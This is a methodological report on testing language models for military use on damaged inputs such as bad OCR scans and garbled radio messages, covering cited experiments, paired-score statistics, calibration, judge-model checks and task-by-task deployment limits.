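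The 53.0 per cent score comes from questions that people wrote by hand specifically about underlined, bold or coloured text, whereas GPT-5 wrote the questions for most document types. It therefore measures performance on questions that depend on formatting, but not how often such questions come up. Ordinary questions about the same pages would probably score higher. The two percentages in each row also measure different things, so the regimes are a way of sorting problems and not a precise scale.

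To locate the losses, Sun and colleagues compared text from PaddleOCR-VL, a strong OCR system, with perfect text. On very long pages, the share of the needed evidence that reached the model fell by 21.8 points and answer accuracy fell by 20.2, so the search probably explains most of the loss. On pages where formatting carried meaning, the evidence share fell by 10.6 points but accuracy fell by 41.2. The search usually found the right passage on these pages, but the text had lost the formatting that showed which words mattered.

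The choice of OCR system made the largest difference on old books with vertical text and traditional Chinese characters. The same model answered the questions each time, but its accuracy was 8.63 per cent with GPT-4o's OCR and 83.45 per cent with HunyuanOCR's. The ten versions of this RAG system averaged roughly 50 per cent on historical documents, but almost none of them scored close to that. A good result on one kind of page is no evidence of how well an OCR system will read another. MinerU2 scored 87.9 per cent on very high-resolution pages, more than all but two of its rivals, but 0.1 per cent for reading these old books.

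Sun and colleagues report that perfect text gave 100 per cent answer accuracy on every document type, which would make OCR responsible for every wrong answer. In a later experiment in the same paper, GPT-5 scored only 89.8 per cent with perfect text. The exact size of the loss from OCR depends on the 100 per cent figure, though the ranking of document types does not.

### Errors by language and type

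Coalition partners' papers and captured documents may be in any language, and OCR quality varies greatly between them. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, compared about 60,000 questions on old books and newspapers in three languages. Six models answered each question from the raw OCR text and from a corrected version, which makes these matched pairs. The table shows how often replies from Qwen2.5 72B contained the correct answer:

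| Language | Average CER | Corrected text | OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| French | 5.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| German | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |

Scores fell by twice as many points in French as in English, although the French text had about half the error rate. The most likely explanation is a flaw in the English clean text. For most of the English questions, GPT-3.5 rather than a person corrected the text, so it may still contain errors, which would lower the clean score and shrink the drop. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, lost 11.9 points on 513 English questions with hand-corrected text, compared with 4.0 on the full English set, though the two sets also differ in other ways. Testers who use a language model to prepare the clean text risk the same problem.

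The German results are of little use for judging models. A native speaker rated 100 of the German questions at 1.6 out of 5 for relevance and their answers at 1.6 for correctness, and Piryani and colleagues explain that even the corrected German text was full of errors. With such questions, a model could be expected to score low on both the OCR text and the corrected text.

The team also sorted the paragraphs by how many errors of each type they had. In English and French, substitutions did the most harm, while insertions did little until they became frequent. This fits the earlier point about numbers, since a substitution can turn one valid word or figure into another. But a paragraph with many substitutions is likely to have many errors of other types, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The paper also uses "insertion" both for a character that someone must add to repair the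 text and for an extra character that the OCR added. Testers who report errors by type should state which meaning they use, and should introduce each type separately into copies of the same paragraph.

### The Army's field translator

The most relevant military tests come from FALCon, the Forward Area Language Converter, which is older than any of these models. It was a laptop with a scanner that the US Army Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s. A soldier scanned a document, OCR turned it into text, and translation software produced rough English. The soldier then decided whether the document was worth sending to a linguist.

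Intelligence and special operations units tried FALCon in Bosnia, Haiti and Panama, according to Holland and DeHart's *OCR Readiness for Army Tasks*. Many of the documents were badly printed, torn, folded or smudged, and the OCR text was often too inaccurate to translate, even for sorting documents, an easy task that does not require high-quality translation, according to *Evaluating embedded machine translation in military field exercises* (2000). Holland and DeHart concluded that the Army needed test pages with typical field damage, and scores that showed whether soldiers could do their task. FALCon later helped inspire a larger system for processing captured and other documents, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence.

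Voss and Van Ess-Dykema tested FALCon with what were in effect matched pairs. They took a paragraph from a leaflet about chickenpox in three languages and ran it through the system twice, once from a scan and once from correct text. They then counted the English words that could help a reader recognise the subject:

| Language | From correct text | From the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 17 of 77 words | 5 of 29 words |
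| Arabic | 8 of 68 words | 7 of 70 words |
| Haitian Creole | 3 of 63 words | 0 of 22 words |

In Spanish, the number of useful words fell by more than two-thirds, but their share fell only from 22 to 17 per cent because the scan had also removed most of the other words. Voss and Van Ess-Dykema relied on the share and were surprised that correct text helped so little. A modern tester would make the same mistake by scoring only the questions for which the search returned a passage. One paragraph in each language is far too little for firm conclusions, and the OCR software was deliberately weak, to simulate the worst case.

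Laoudi and colleagues used more material, the 100 rescanned Arabic documents, and found only a weak correlation between OCR accuracy and translation quality. It was between 0.09 and 0.24, depending on how they scored the translations, so OCR accuracy explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation in quality. The correlation may be weak partly because all the printouts were fairly good, with word accuracy from about 80 to 97 per cent. Laoudi and colleagues also suspect that they should not have counted every word equally, because translation for sorting documents depends mainly on nouns, verbs and other content words.

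These tests suggest that real pages give much worse results than reprinted ones and that average accuracy is a weak guide to usefulness. Their error rates don't apply today because both the OCR and the translation software are long out of date. FALCon also gave a human reader word-by-word clues, whereas a language model turns the same damaged text into a fluent answer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a current model on captured or declassified military papers.

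### Which remedies help?

#### Better OCR and cleaner images

Changing the OCR system is the remedy with the best evidence, given the gap of almost 75 points on old books, but it can be slow. In one recent experiment, a large OCR model took six seconds per document. At that speed, a single installation would need 139 days to process two million documents.

In Kjersten's experiment, using software to clean the images before OCR improved 84 of the 117 documents and worsened 32, yet average accuracy fell slightly, from 22.4 to 21.8 per cent. The fall was due to nine heavily shaded pages, for which the OCR returned nothing before cleaning and invented text afterwards. Without those pages, cleaning raised the average from 24.5 to 31.8 per cent. Returning nothing is also safer than inventing text, because staff can see that they need to look at the original. Testers should therefore include a few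 unreadable pages and count how often the system returns text for them.

#### Correction by a language model

Correction software usually looks for the text that best explains the OCR output. Kjersten describes the classic version, which takes an OCR output *O* and picks the text *T* with the highest value of Pr(*O*|*T*) × Pr(*T*). The first term is the chance that the OCR would turn *T* into *O*, and the second is how common *T* is in ordinary writing.

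OCR correction software that favours common text works for misspelled words but badly for numbers. Suppose the OCR reads 3 per cent of ones as sevens and 97 per cent of sevens correctly, and reports of 12 trucks are 50 times as common as reports of 72. When the OCR produces 72, the software weights each possible original by how common it is, so 12 scores 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 and 72 scores 0.97. The software changes 72 to 12, which is right most of the time. But it makes the same change when a patrol really did see 72 trucks, and the commander is told there were 12. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it also favours likely text.

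Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B correct the OCR text before it answered the 513 English questions with hand-corrected originals:

| Text the model read | Reply matches the answer exactly | Reply contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-corrected | 16.8% | 58.1% |
| Raw OCR | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| OCR corrected by the model | 12.3% | 43.1% |

The paper concludes that correction improved performance on every measure, but the last column shows 16 fewer replies that contained the right answer, despite 15 more exact matches. The tidier text may have led to tidier answers while some names and figures changed, but the paper gives no breakdown. Correcting the answer instead of the source text was worse than no correction on all three measures. A defence test can use the same count of repairs, new errors and filled gaps as the radio example, with a separate count for digits.

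#### Models that read the image

Some models use image-based retrieval, which searches page images instead of OCR text. The software divides each page image into patches and converts each patch and each word of the question into a list of numbers. It then picks the pages whose patches best match the words. The search therefore includes stamps, columns and crossed-out words.

Most, Winjum and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in OCR Translation?*, compared this method with OCR on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy. Two people sorted the pages by quality. Here is how often the right document was among the first five results:

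| Page quality | Image-based | Nougat OCR | Llama OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 41% | 30% | 64% |
| Clean scan | 36% | 43% | 65% |
| Imperfect scan | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| Almost illegible | 31% | 30% | 59% |

Llama's OCR did best at every level, which the researchers hadn't expected. But the comparison was uneven, because the OCR model had 90 billion parameters and the image model had 7 billion. Also, a text-only model wrote the questions from text extracted from each page. If Llama's OCR extracted that text, none of the questions were about words it had failed to read. On a set of documents that the image model had been trained for, the image model scored 67 per cent and each kind of OCR scored 41 per cent.

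The table also doesn't show how much bad scanning lowers scores, because each row contains different documents. Many of the digital originals were slides. When Most and colleagues left slides out, Llama's score on digital originals fell to 53 per cent, below its score on almost illegible pages. Measuring the effect of scan quality would require scans of the same document at several qualities.

A model can also search using text and then answer from images of the pages it finds. When Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, it answered 73.5 per cent of questions correctly from OCR text and 52.9 per cent from images of the retrieved pages. Using perfect text for the search raised accuracy from images only to 54.0 per cent, so the errors came mainly from reading the images. However, on pages where formatting carried meaning, images raised accuracy from 40.3 to 51.6 per cent. GPT-5 is more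 than a year old, and a newer model could well read images better. A headquarters should test its own model with both text and images to see whether images help on the kinds of page where its OCR loses most.

#### Keeping the image beside the text

A system can show staff the relevant part of the scan next to each answer, so they can check whether the page says 12 or 72. This takes little effort and leaves the original evidence intact. None of these experiments measured how many errors staff catch this way, and tired staff may stop checking the scan. A tester can plant wrong numbers in the OCR text, give one group only the answers and another the answers with the image, and compare how many errors each group finds and how long it takes.

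Staff will check more carefully if the system points to the doubtful places. For example, it can run two OCR programs and flag every digit on which they disagree. If each misreads 2 per cent of digits independently, about 4 per cent of digits get a flag, and both programs are wrong on only 1 in 2,500. Real programs will share more mistakes, because a smudge that makes one misread a digit often does the same to the other. The tester can measure this overlap on the hand-checked sample of pages by counting the digits that both programs misread in the same way.

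## Measuring the difference between clean and degraded scores

Radio noise, bad scans and new code names all leave the tester with the same kind of data, a list of matched pairs with a mark of right or wrong for each version. Each version has its own answer key, so a correct abstention counts as right. In one invented test, a model answers 400 pairs and gets 336 of the clean items right (84 per cent) and 304 of the degraded ones (76 per cent):

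| | Degraded version right | Degraded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 288 | 48 |
| Clean version wrong | 16 | 48 |

The accuracy drop is (48 − 16)/400, or 8 points. The flip rate is (48 + 16)/400, or 16 per cent.

### Is the drop larger than chance would produce?

If the damage had no effect on average, the expected split of the 64 flips would be 32 to 32. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the real split is from an even one. With *a* pairs going from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right, the statistic is

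(*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*) = (48 − 16)²/64 = 16.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5 per cent of tests, and a value of 16 or more in about one in 16,000 tests. The formula leaves out pairs with the same mark on both versions, because they show no difference in either direction.

The formula is unreliable when there are few flips, so an exact calculation is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, treat each flip as a coin toss. The chance of 48 or more heads in 64 tosses is about 4 in 100,000. They designed the test to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, but the same arithmetic applies to one model on two versions of a question.

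A headquarters also needs to know how large the drop might really be. Each pair scores 1 if the model's answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, and the variance of the scores is the flip rate minus the square of the drop, here 0.16 − 0.0064 = 0.1536. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the drop is √(0.1536/400), or 1.96 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point drop, from about 4.2 to 11.8 points.

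Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from 2.5 to 13.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free". Pairing narrows the interval because hard questions tend to be hard in both versions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out.

### Several variants of one report

The interval of 4.2 to 11.8 points assumes 400 unrelated pairs. The pairs would be related if the tester wrote 100 reports and made four variants of each. If one report has a confusing layout, the model may fail on all four of its variants, so they provide less evidence than four separate reports would.

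The within-report correlation measures how alike the pair scores from one report are, with 0 for no more alike than scores from different reports and 1 for identical. With *m* variants per report and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the drop grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, from 1.96 to 2.70 points, and the interval widens to about 2.7 to 13.3. The 400 pairs carry as much information as 211 unrelated ones. Using 200 reports with two variants each would reduce the design effect to 1.3, so writing more reports improves precision more than making more variants.

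Miller's method calculates the standard error from the scores, so the tester doesn't have to guess the correlation. The tester subtracts the average drop from each pair's score, adds up the results for each report, squares these totals and sums them. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of pairs, is the clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly draws whole questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculates the result. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations.

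### Repeating the clean condition

Some of the 64 flips would have happened even if the inputs had not been damaged. Kübler and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice on more than 25,000 questions, with the same hardware and settings. Its overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, but 1.3 per cent of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent. A model running at a higher sampling temperature will usually flip more answers.

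The test therefore needs a second run of the clean items as a baseline, as the test for reworded questions does. Repeating the degraded items as well separates the effect of the damage from run-to-run variation more exactly. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers an item correctly when it is clean, and *q* the chance when it is degraded. The results of a clean run and a degraded run then differ with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Those of two clean runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and those of two degraded runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when the damage does not change the chance of a correct answer to that item.

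Suppose that in the invented test, two clean runs disagree on 5 per cent of items and two degraded runs disagree on 9 per cent. The average is 7 per cent, so randomness accounts for 7 percentage points of the 16 per cent flip rate and the damage accounts for the other 9.

Random flips occur in both directions, so they widen the confidence interval around the accuracy drop without biasing it. Averaging several answers to each item narrows the interval. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together reduced it to between 2 and 4.

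Repeating questions can reduce the variance of a score only so far, because it doesn't add new questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, having the model answer every question twice cuts the variance by a third and four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Testers should average the repeated answers to each question rather than count them as extra questions.

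### Testing against an acceptable drop

A supplier's report of "no significant drop" on degraded inputs can mean only that the test was small. If the invented test had only 50 pairs, with six going from right to wrong and two the other way, the drop would still be 8 points and the flip rate 16 per cent. McNemar's statistic would be 2, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The interval would run from −2.9 to 18.9 points, so the result would be compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly a fifth of the answers.

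In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would be acceptable, or with the item-by-item results a reader would need to check the claim. A claim that bad scans make no difference has the same logical form, even though compression doesn't damage the input.

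The remedy is to set a maximum acceptable drop before the test and make the model show that its drop is smaller. Singh uses two one-sided tests, because a compressed model should be neither much worse nor much better than the original. In a crisis test only a loss matters, so one of the two is enough. The model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. Here are three results against a 5-point limit, all with a flip rate of 16 per cent:

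| Test | Drop | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated pairs | 8 points | −2.9 to 18.9 | No | Not shown |
| 400 pairs from 100 reports | 8 points | 2.7 to 13.3 | Yes | Not shown |
| 2,000 unrelated pairs | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | Yes | Yes |

The model in the 2,000-pair test has a real drop but still passes, because the drop is small. The model in the 400-pair test has not passed, and it would not pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level either, which is slightly more lenient than this interval but would still give an upper bound of 12.4 points. The result doesn't prove that the true drop exceeds 5 points, since the interval extends down to 2.7. More reports could show whether it does, but until then the headquarters has no evidence that the loss is acceptable.

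The size of test needed depends mostly on how often answers flip. Singh's formula for the number of unrelated pairs is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate/*m*²,

where *m* is the acceptable drop. It gives a model with no true drop an 80 per cent chance of passing. With a 16 per cent flip rate and a 5-point limit, *n* is 396. The design effect of 1.9 raises this to 752 pairs, or 188 reports with four variants each. If the true drop is 3 points, the test has to distinguish 3 from 5, so *m* is effectively 2 points and even unrelated pairs would have to number nearly 2,500.

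Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing questions whose answers seldom flip, and they cut one large question set almost in half this way. The method works for detecting whether a model got worse, but it doesn't suit a test against a fixed limit, because removing stable questions makes the average drop larger. They also chose these questions by running the model repeatedly on clean text, and a model that answers a question consistently on clean text may still get it wrong when a scanner misreads a digit.

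### What the average drop hides

#### Severity curves

A severity curve plots accuracy against the amount of damage. These two invented models lose an average of 12 points over the three damaged levels:

| | Clean | 1 word in 20 lost | 1 word in 10 lost | 1 word in 4 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 82% | 79% | 55% |
| Model B | 84% | 77% | 73% | 66% |

Model A is better for a headquarters with fairly good radio links, and Model B for one with poor links. Where a curve falls steeply, as Model A's does between the last two levels, the tester should add a level in between.

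*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) built such levels into a French test of six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The heavier version of each question kept every edit from the lighter one and added more. Across all kinds of edit, the heavier versions lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Typing errors did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 4 points when they affected a tenth of the words. But the rules for making errors left every number unchanged, so these small drops don't measure the effect of an error in a time or a grid reference.

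How much scores fall as noise increases also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) raised the rate of typing errors from zero to 10, 40 and 70 per cent. Accuracy fell further on mathematics problems than on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which the Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed at the 10 per cent level.

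#### The worst subgroup

Suppose that 20 of the 100 reports in the invented test ask for a number and the other 80 ask for something else:

| Answer | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 80 | 20 | 4 | 20 points |
| Anything else | 320 | 28 | 12 | 5 points |

The 8-point average describes neither group well. The figure for numbers is also much less certain, with an interval of about 5 to 35 points at the same within-report correlation. If a tester looks at ten unrelated subgroups with no real drop, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5 per cent level. Testers should name the important subgroups in advance and report all of them. If they find a bad result in a subgroup they hadn't planned to examine, they should test it again on fresh items.

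#### Errors weighted by consequence

Two models can make the same number of errors but cause very different amounts of harm. If each gets 96 of the 400 degraded items wrong, Model A might make 80 needless abstentions and give 16 false answers, while Model B makes 16 needless abstentions and gives 80 false answers. With a penalty of 1 for each needless abstention and 5 for each false answer, Model A's total penalty is 160 and Model B's is 416.

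Staff may disagree about whether the second penalty should be 5 or 20. The choice doesn't affect the ranking here, because Model A does better whenever a false answer carries a larger penalty than an abstention. If the ranking did change within the range staff consider reasonable, the test report should give the results at both ends of that range.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

False answers do less harm if the model signals its doubt. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

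ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

In the invented test, suppose the model states 90 per cent confidence on 300 items and 70 per cent on the other 100, whether the text is clean or degraded:

| Stated confidence | Items | Right when clean | Right when degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 249 (83%) |
| 70% | 100 | 66 (66%) | 55 (55%) |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 1 point on clean text (0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) to 9 points on degraded text (0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 15). An officer who relies only on answers with 90 per cent confidence would act on 30 wrong answers with clean text and 51 with degraded text.

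In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measure the share of all answers that are both wrong and highly confident, which here rises from 7.5 to 12.8 per cent. That measure suits a defence test well, though part of their experiment is weak evidence about missing information. They added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to medical questions but left the questions unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82 and 84 per cent. A model may stay confident after such a warning simply because the question is still complete.

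Experiments that degraded the input gave more worrying results. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a two-billion-parameter model's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90 per cent under every image condition, even when simulated low light cut its accuracy to 22 per cent. The probabilities it assigned to its possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its stated confidence did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two eight-billion-parameter models a correct passage, then added two that contradicted it. Calibration error rose, while average confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence.

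Liu and colleagues then trained models to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict. That is reasonable for encyclopedia questions but not for patrol reports, whose facts won't be in a model's training data.

A tester can correct confidence scores by comparing them with actual accuracy on a sample, but a correction based on clean text may not work on damaged text. In the French test it did work, reducing one model's ECE on the heavier versions from 5.6 to 2.4 points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports only partial success with text in capitals, which many military messages use. Capitals lowered the model's accuracy from 68 to 50 per cent and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The clean-text correction reduced the error to 0.169, while a correction based on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. A headquarters should therefore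 include degraded messages in the sample it uses for the correction.

The size of the effect is often uncertain. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typing errors in 20 per cent of characters lowered a small model's accuracy by 10 points. Its calibration error rose by 0.03, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.09, so calibration may not have worsened, or may have worsened substantially. Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested newer and larger ones and found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it used undamaged logic problems.

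A low ECE alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. A model with 84 per cent confidence on every clean item in the invented test would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't show which answers to check. Testers should also report how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Checking the judge model

All these figures depend on correct marking. A judge model usually marks open-ended answers, and its errors can lower the degraded score even when the tested model is equally accurate on clean and degraded items. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of both, but gives more cautious answers to the degraded items. If the judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of the right answers to clean items and 12 per cent of the right answers to degraded items, the scores are 78.4 and 70.4 per cent, an 8-point drop caused entirely by the judge.

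*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found this kind of strictness in a test on legal questions. A judge model and human graders agreed on 88.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, but the judge wrongly failed 10.8 per cent of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9 per cent. The judge therefore scored GPT-4o at 62.1 per cent, while the human graders scored it at 72.0 per cent. Some of the wrongly failed answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge. A judge could easily fail an answer such as "The trucks crossed before 0640, exact time not given" for the same reason.

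A judge can also be too lenient, especially if it sees the clean report, which the readers who set a variant's answer key never see. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which used incomplete questions, most low-agreement cases came from a judge matching keywords or marking too leniently. The judge should therefore get the variant's answer key but not the clean report.

To check the judge, people grade a sample of answers from each condition without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include abstentions and both passes and fails. If it contains a larger share of fails than the full test, the tester has to weight the results to match. For each condition, the tester then calculates *t*, the share of right answers that the judge passes, and *f*, the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the judge's score is *r*, the corrected accuracy is

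(*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

In the legal test, *t* is 85.0 per cent and *f* is 3.2 per cent, so the judge's score of 62.1 per cent is corrected to 72.0. Each condition needs its own correction, because *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can be uneven across a test set. A small sample also makes the correction imprecise. If 80 of the sampled answers are right and the judge passes 88 per cent of them, *t* is uncertain by about 7 points either way, nearly as much as the drop in the invented test. Several hundred answers per condition would be safer, and the final interval should include this uncertainty.

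The sample must come from the models under test. In *BenGER* (2026), which graded solutions to German legal problems, judge and human marks for correctness correlated at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on model-written ones. Agreement on average can also hide errors on particular kinds of answer. The judge in *MA-Bench*, for example, ranked models consistently but found far more critical mistakes than the planners did.

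A simple program can score short answers without a judge, but the result still depends on how the program extracts the answer. Singh changed only the rule that extracted the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems went from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. If damaged inputs make a model write "12 (possibly 72)" instead of "12", a program that takes the last number will count a change of format as a change of answer. Reading all 64 flipped pairs by hand would catch this and take an afternoon.

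## Combining the conditions and deciding whether to use the model

A crisis message can have several defects at once, and two defects that do little harm separately can do a lot together. Suppose a scanner turns "12 WALNUT" into "12 WA1NVT". A model can usually repair a damaged ordinary word, such as "trvcks", and it can look up an intact code name in the glossary. Neither method works well on a damaged code name, because the model doesn't know the word and an exact search for "WA1NVT" finds no entry. A careful reader would still match the two spellings, so the answer counts as recoverable.

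In an invented test, the scores might look like this:

| Input | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | |
| Code name, with glossary | 88% | 2 points |
| Scan errors | 86% | 4 points |
| Both | 60% | 30 points |

The separate drops add up to only 6 points, but the combined drop is 30. The difference of 24 points is the interaction. An interaction can also be negative, because a bad scan can't lower the score on a question that the model already gets wrong when a fact is missing.

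### Nine runs instead of 81

With four factors (terminology, completeness, transmission damage and scan quality) at three levels each, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations. Running the model on all of them is fairly easy, but setting the answer keys takes a lot of reading. For 100 reports, two readers would each have to read 8,100 versions, which would take 270 hours in total at a minute per version.

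A nine-run design needs 30 hours. In the table, 0 means no damage, 1 mild and 2 severe:

| Run | Terminology | Completeness | Transmission | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns together contain each of the nine possible pairs of levels exactly once. For example, severe terminology is paired with a severe scan in run 7, a mild scan in run 8 and a clean scan in run 9. This design is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the scientific test methods listed in the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

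The tester should apply the changes in the order they would happen to a radio message that a clerk prints and files. New terms come first, then missing facts, lost words and scanning errors.

The design includes only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels, so a failure that needs three particular levels has a one-in-three chance of appearing. Every run after the first damages exactly three factors, so the design never tests one or two kinds of damage alone, or all four together.

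The third problem is that the design can't identify which pair of conditions caused a failure. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points only when terminology and completeness are both severe, which happens only in run 9. Each level of each factor appears in three runs, so the average for severe terminology falls by 10 points. The averages for mild transmission damage and clean scans fall by the same amount, though neither contributed to the failure. To find the cause, the tester can repeat run 9 three times, each time restoring one of the three damaged factors to its clean state. The score should recover when the tester restores terminology or completeness, but not transmission.

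The single-condition tests already supply eight more runs, two for each factor, one mild and one severe. Adding one run with all four factors severe makes 18 in total, still far fewer than 81.

There is little published evidence on combined damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, OCR errors and poor search together lowered the score by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, but poor search isn't damage to the text itself. The military tests don't show how types of damage combine either, because Li and colleagues tested omissions and contradictions separately and *MA-Bench* has no clean version. A tester therefore has no good reason to assume that separate drops in score add up.

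### Setting limits for each task

A headquarters should decide task by task whether to use the model, use it with limits, or not use it, because the same model can be good enough for one task and dangerous for another. Checking that the drop in accuracy stays within the limit the tester set in advance is not enough, because a model can lose very little accuracy and still be too inaccurate to use. The headquarters also needs to know what harm an error could cause and how trained staff perform on the same inputs.

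The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives a basis for comparing the model with staff. It requires teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable when AI supports or replaces an existing method, including human judgement. It also lets them argue that the AI carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces.

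For a fair comparison, the staff should be people who normally do the job, working with the damaged inputs, glossary and time limit they would have in a crisis. The readers who set the answer keys can't serve as the baseline, because they worked without time pressure and would score almost perfectly against their own agreed answers.

Here is an invented example of one model tested on two tasks:

| Share of false answers | Summarising routine reports | Extracting grid references from scans |
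|---|---|---|
| Limit set before the test | 3% | 1% |
| Model on clean inputs | 0.8% | 0% |
| Model on crisis inputs | 1.5% | 8% |
| Trained staff on crisis inputs | 2% | 1% |
| Decision | Use | Do not use |

The summaries covered 200 reports with ten key facts each, and the model misstated 30 of the 2,000 facts (1.5 per cent). Errors in the same report tend to be related, and the 95 per cent confidence interval that allows for this is about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent, which is below the limit. The model also left out 7 per cent of the facts, compared with 9 per cent for staff. An officer who doubts a summary can open the original report, so most errors would cause a delay of a few minutes.

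The model gave a false grid reference on 32 of the 400 scanned pages and abstained on another 16, or 4 per cent. If staff take two minutes to read a page, the model saves them 192 minutes per 100 pages, since they still have to read the four on which it abstains. But it also gives seven more false references than they would. Using it makes sense only if the harm from each false reference is worth less than about 27 minutes of staff time, and sending a convoy to the wrong crossing does far more harm than that. The model would have been approved for this task if it had been tested only on clean pages.

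Strict limits also need large tests. If a model makes no errors on *n* unrelated pages, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 pages without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

#### Use with limits

The headquarters might still use the model for grid references if staff compare every digit with the page image. The headquarters would need to test this check separately. Suppose staff catch six of the eight false references in every 100 pages and spend 30 seconds on each page. Two false references remain, one more than staff would make alone, and the headquarters saves 142 minutes. This result might be acceptable for finding a supply dump in a rear area, but not for choosing a target.

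Another option is to let the model extract coordinates only from digital files, on which it made no errors. The software should then block extraction from scans, because users can easily forget a warning in the user guide during a crisis.

### What a buyer can test

A buyer's access to the model limits how much a test can reveal. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, a Virginia Tech survey of test methods, describe three levels of access, each with an invented case:

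| Access | Invented case | When the buyer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("white box"): training data, code and weights | An in-house tool that finds people and organisations in financial records | Throughout the model's life |
| Partial ("grey box"): fine-tuning data, but not the original training data or weights | A tool that fills in internal forms, retrained every six months | During fine-tuning and after each retraining |
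| None ("black box"): only inputs and outputs | Drones that search disaster sites and take commands by text | Once, before a large purchase |

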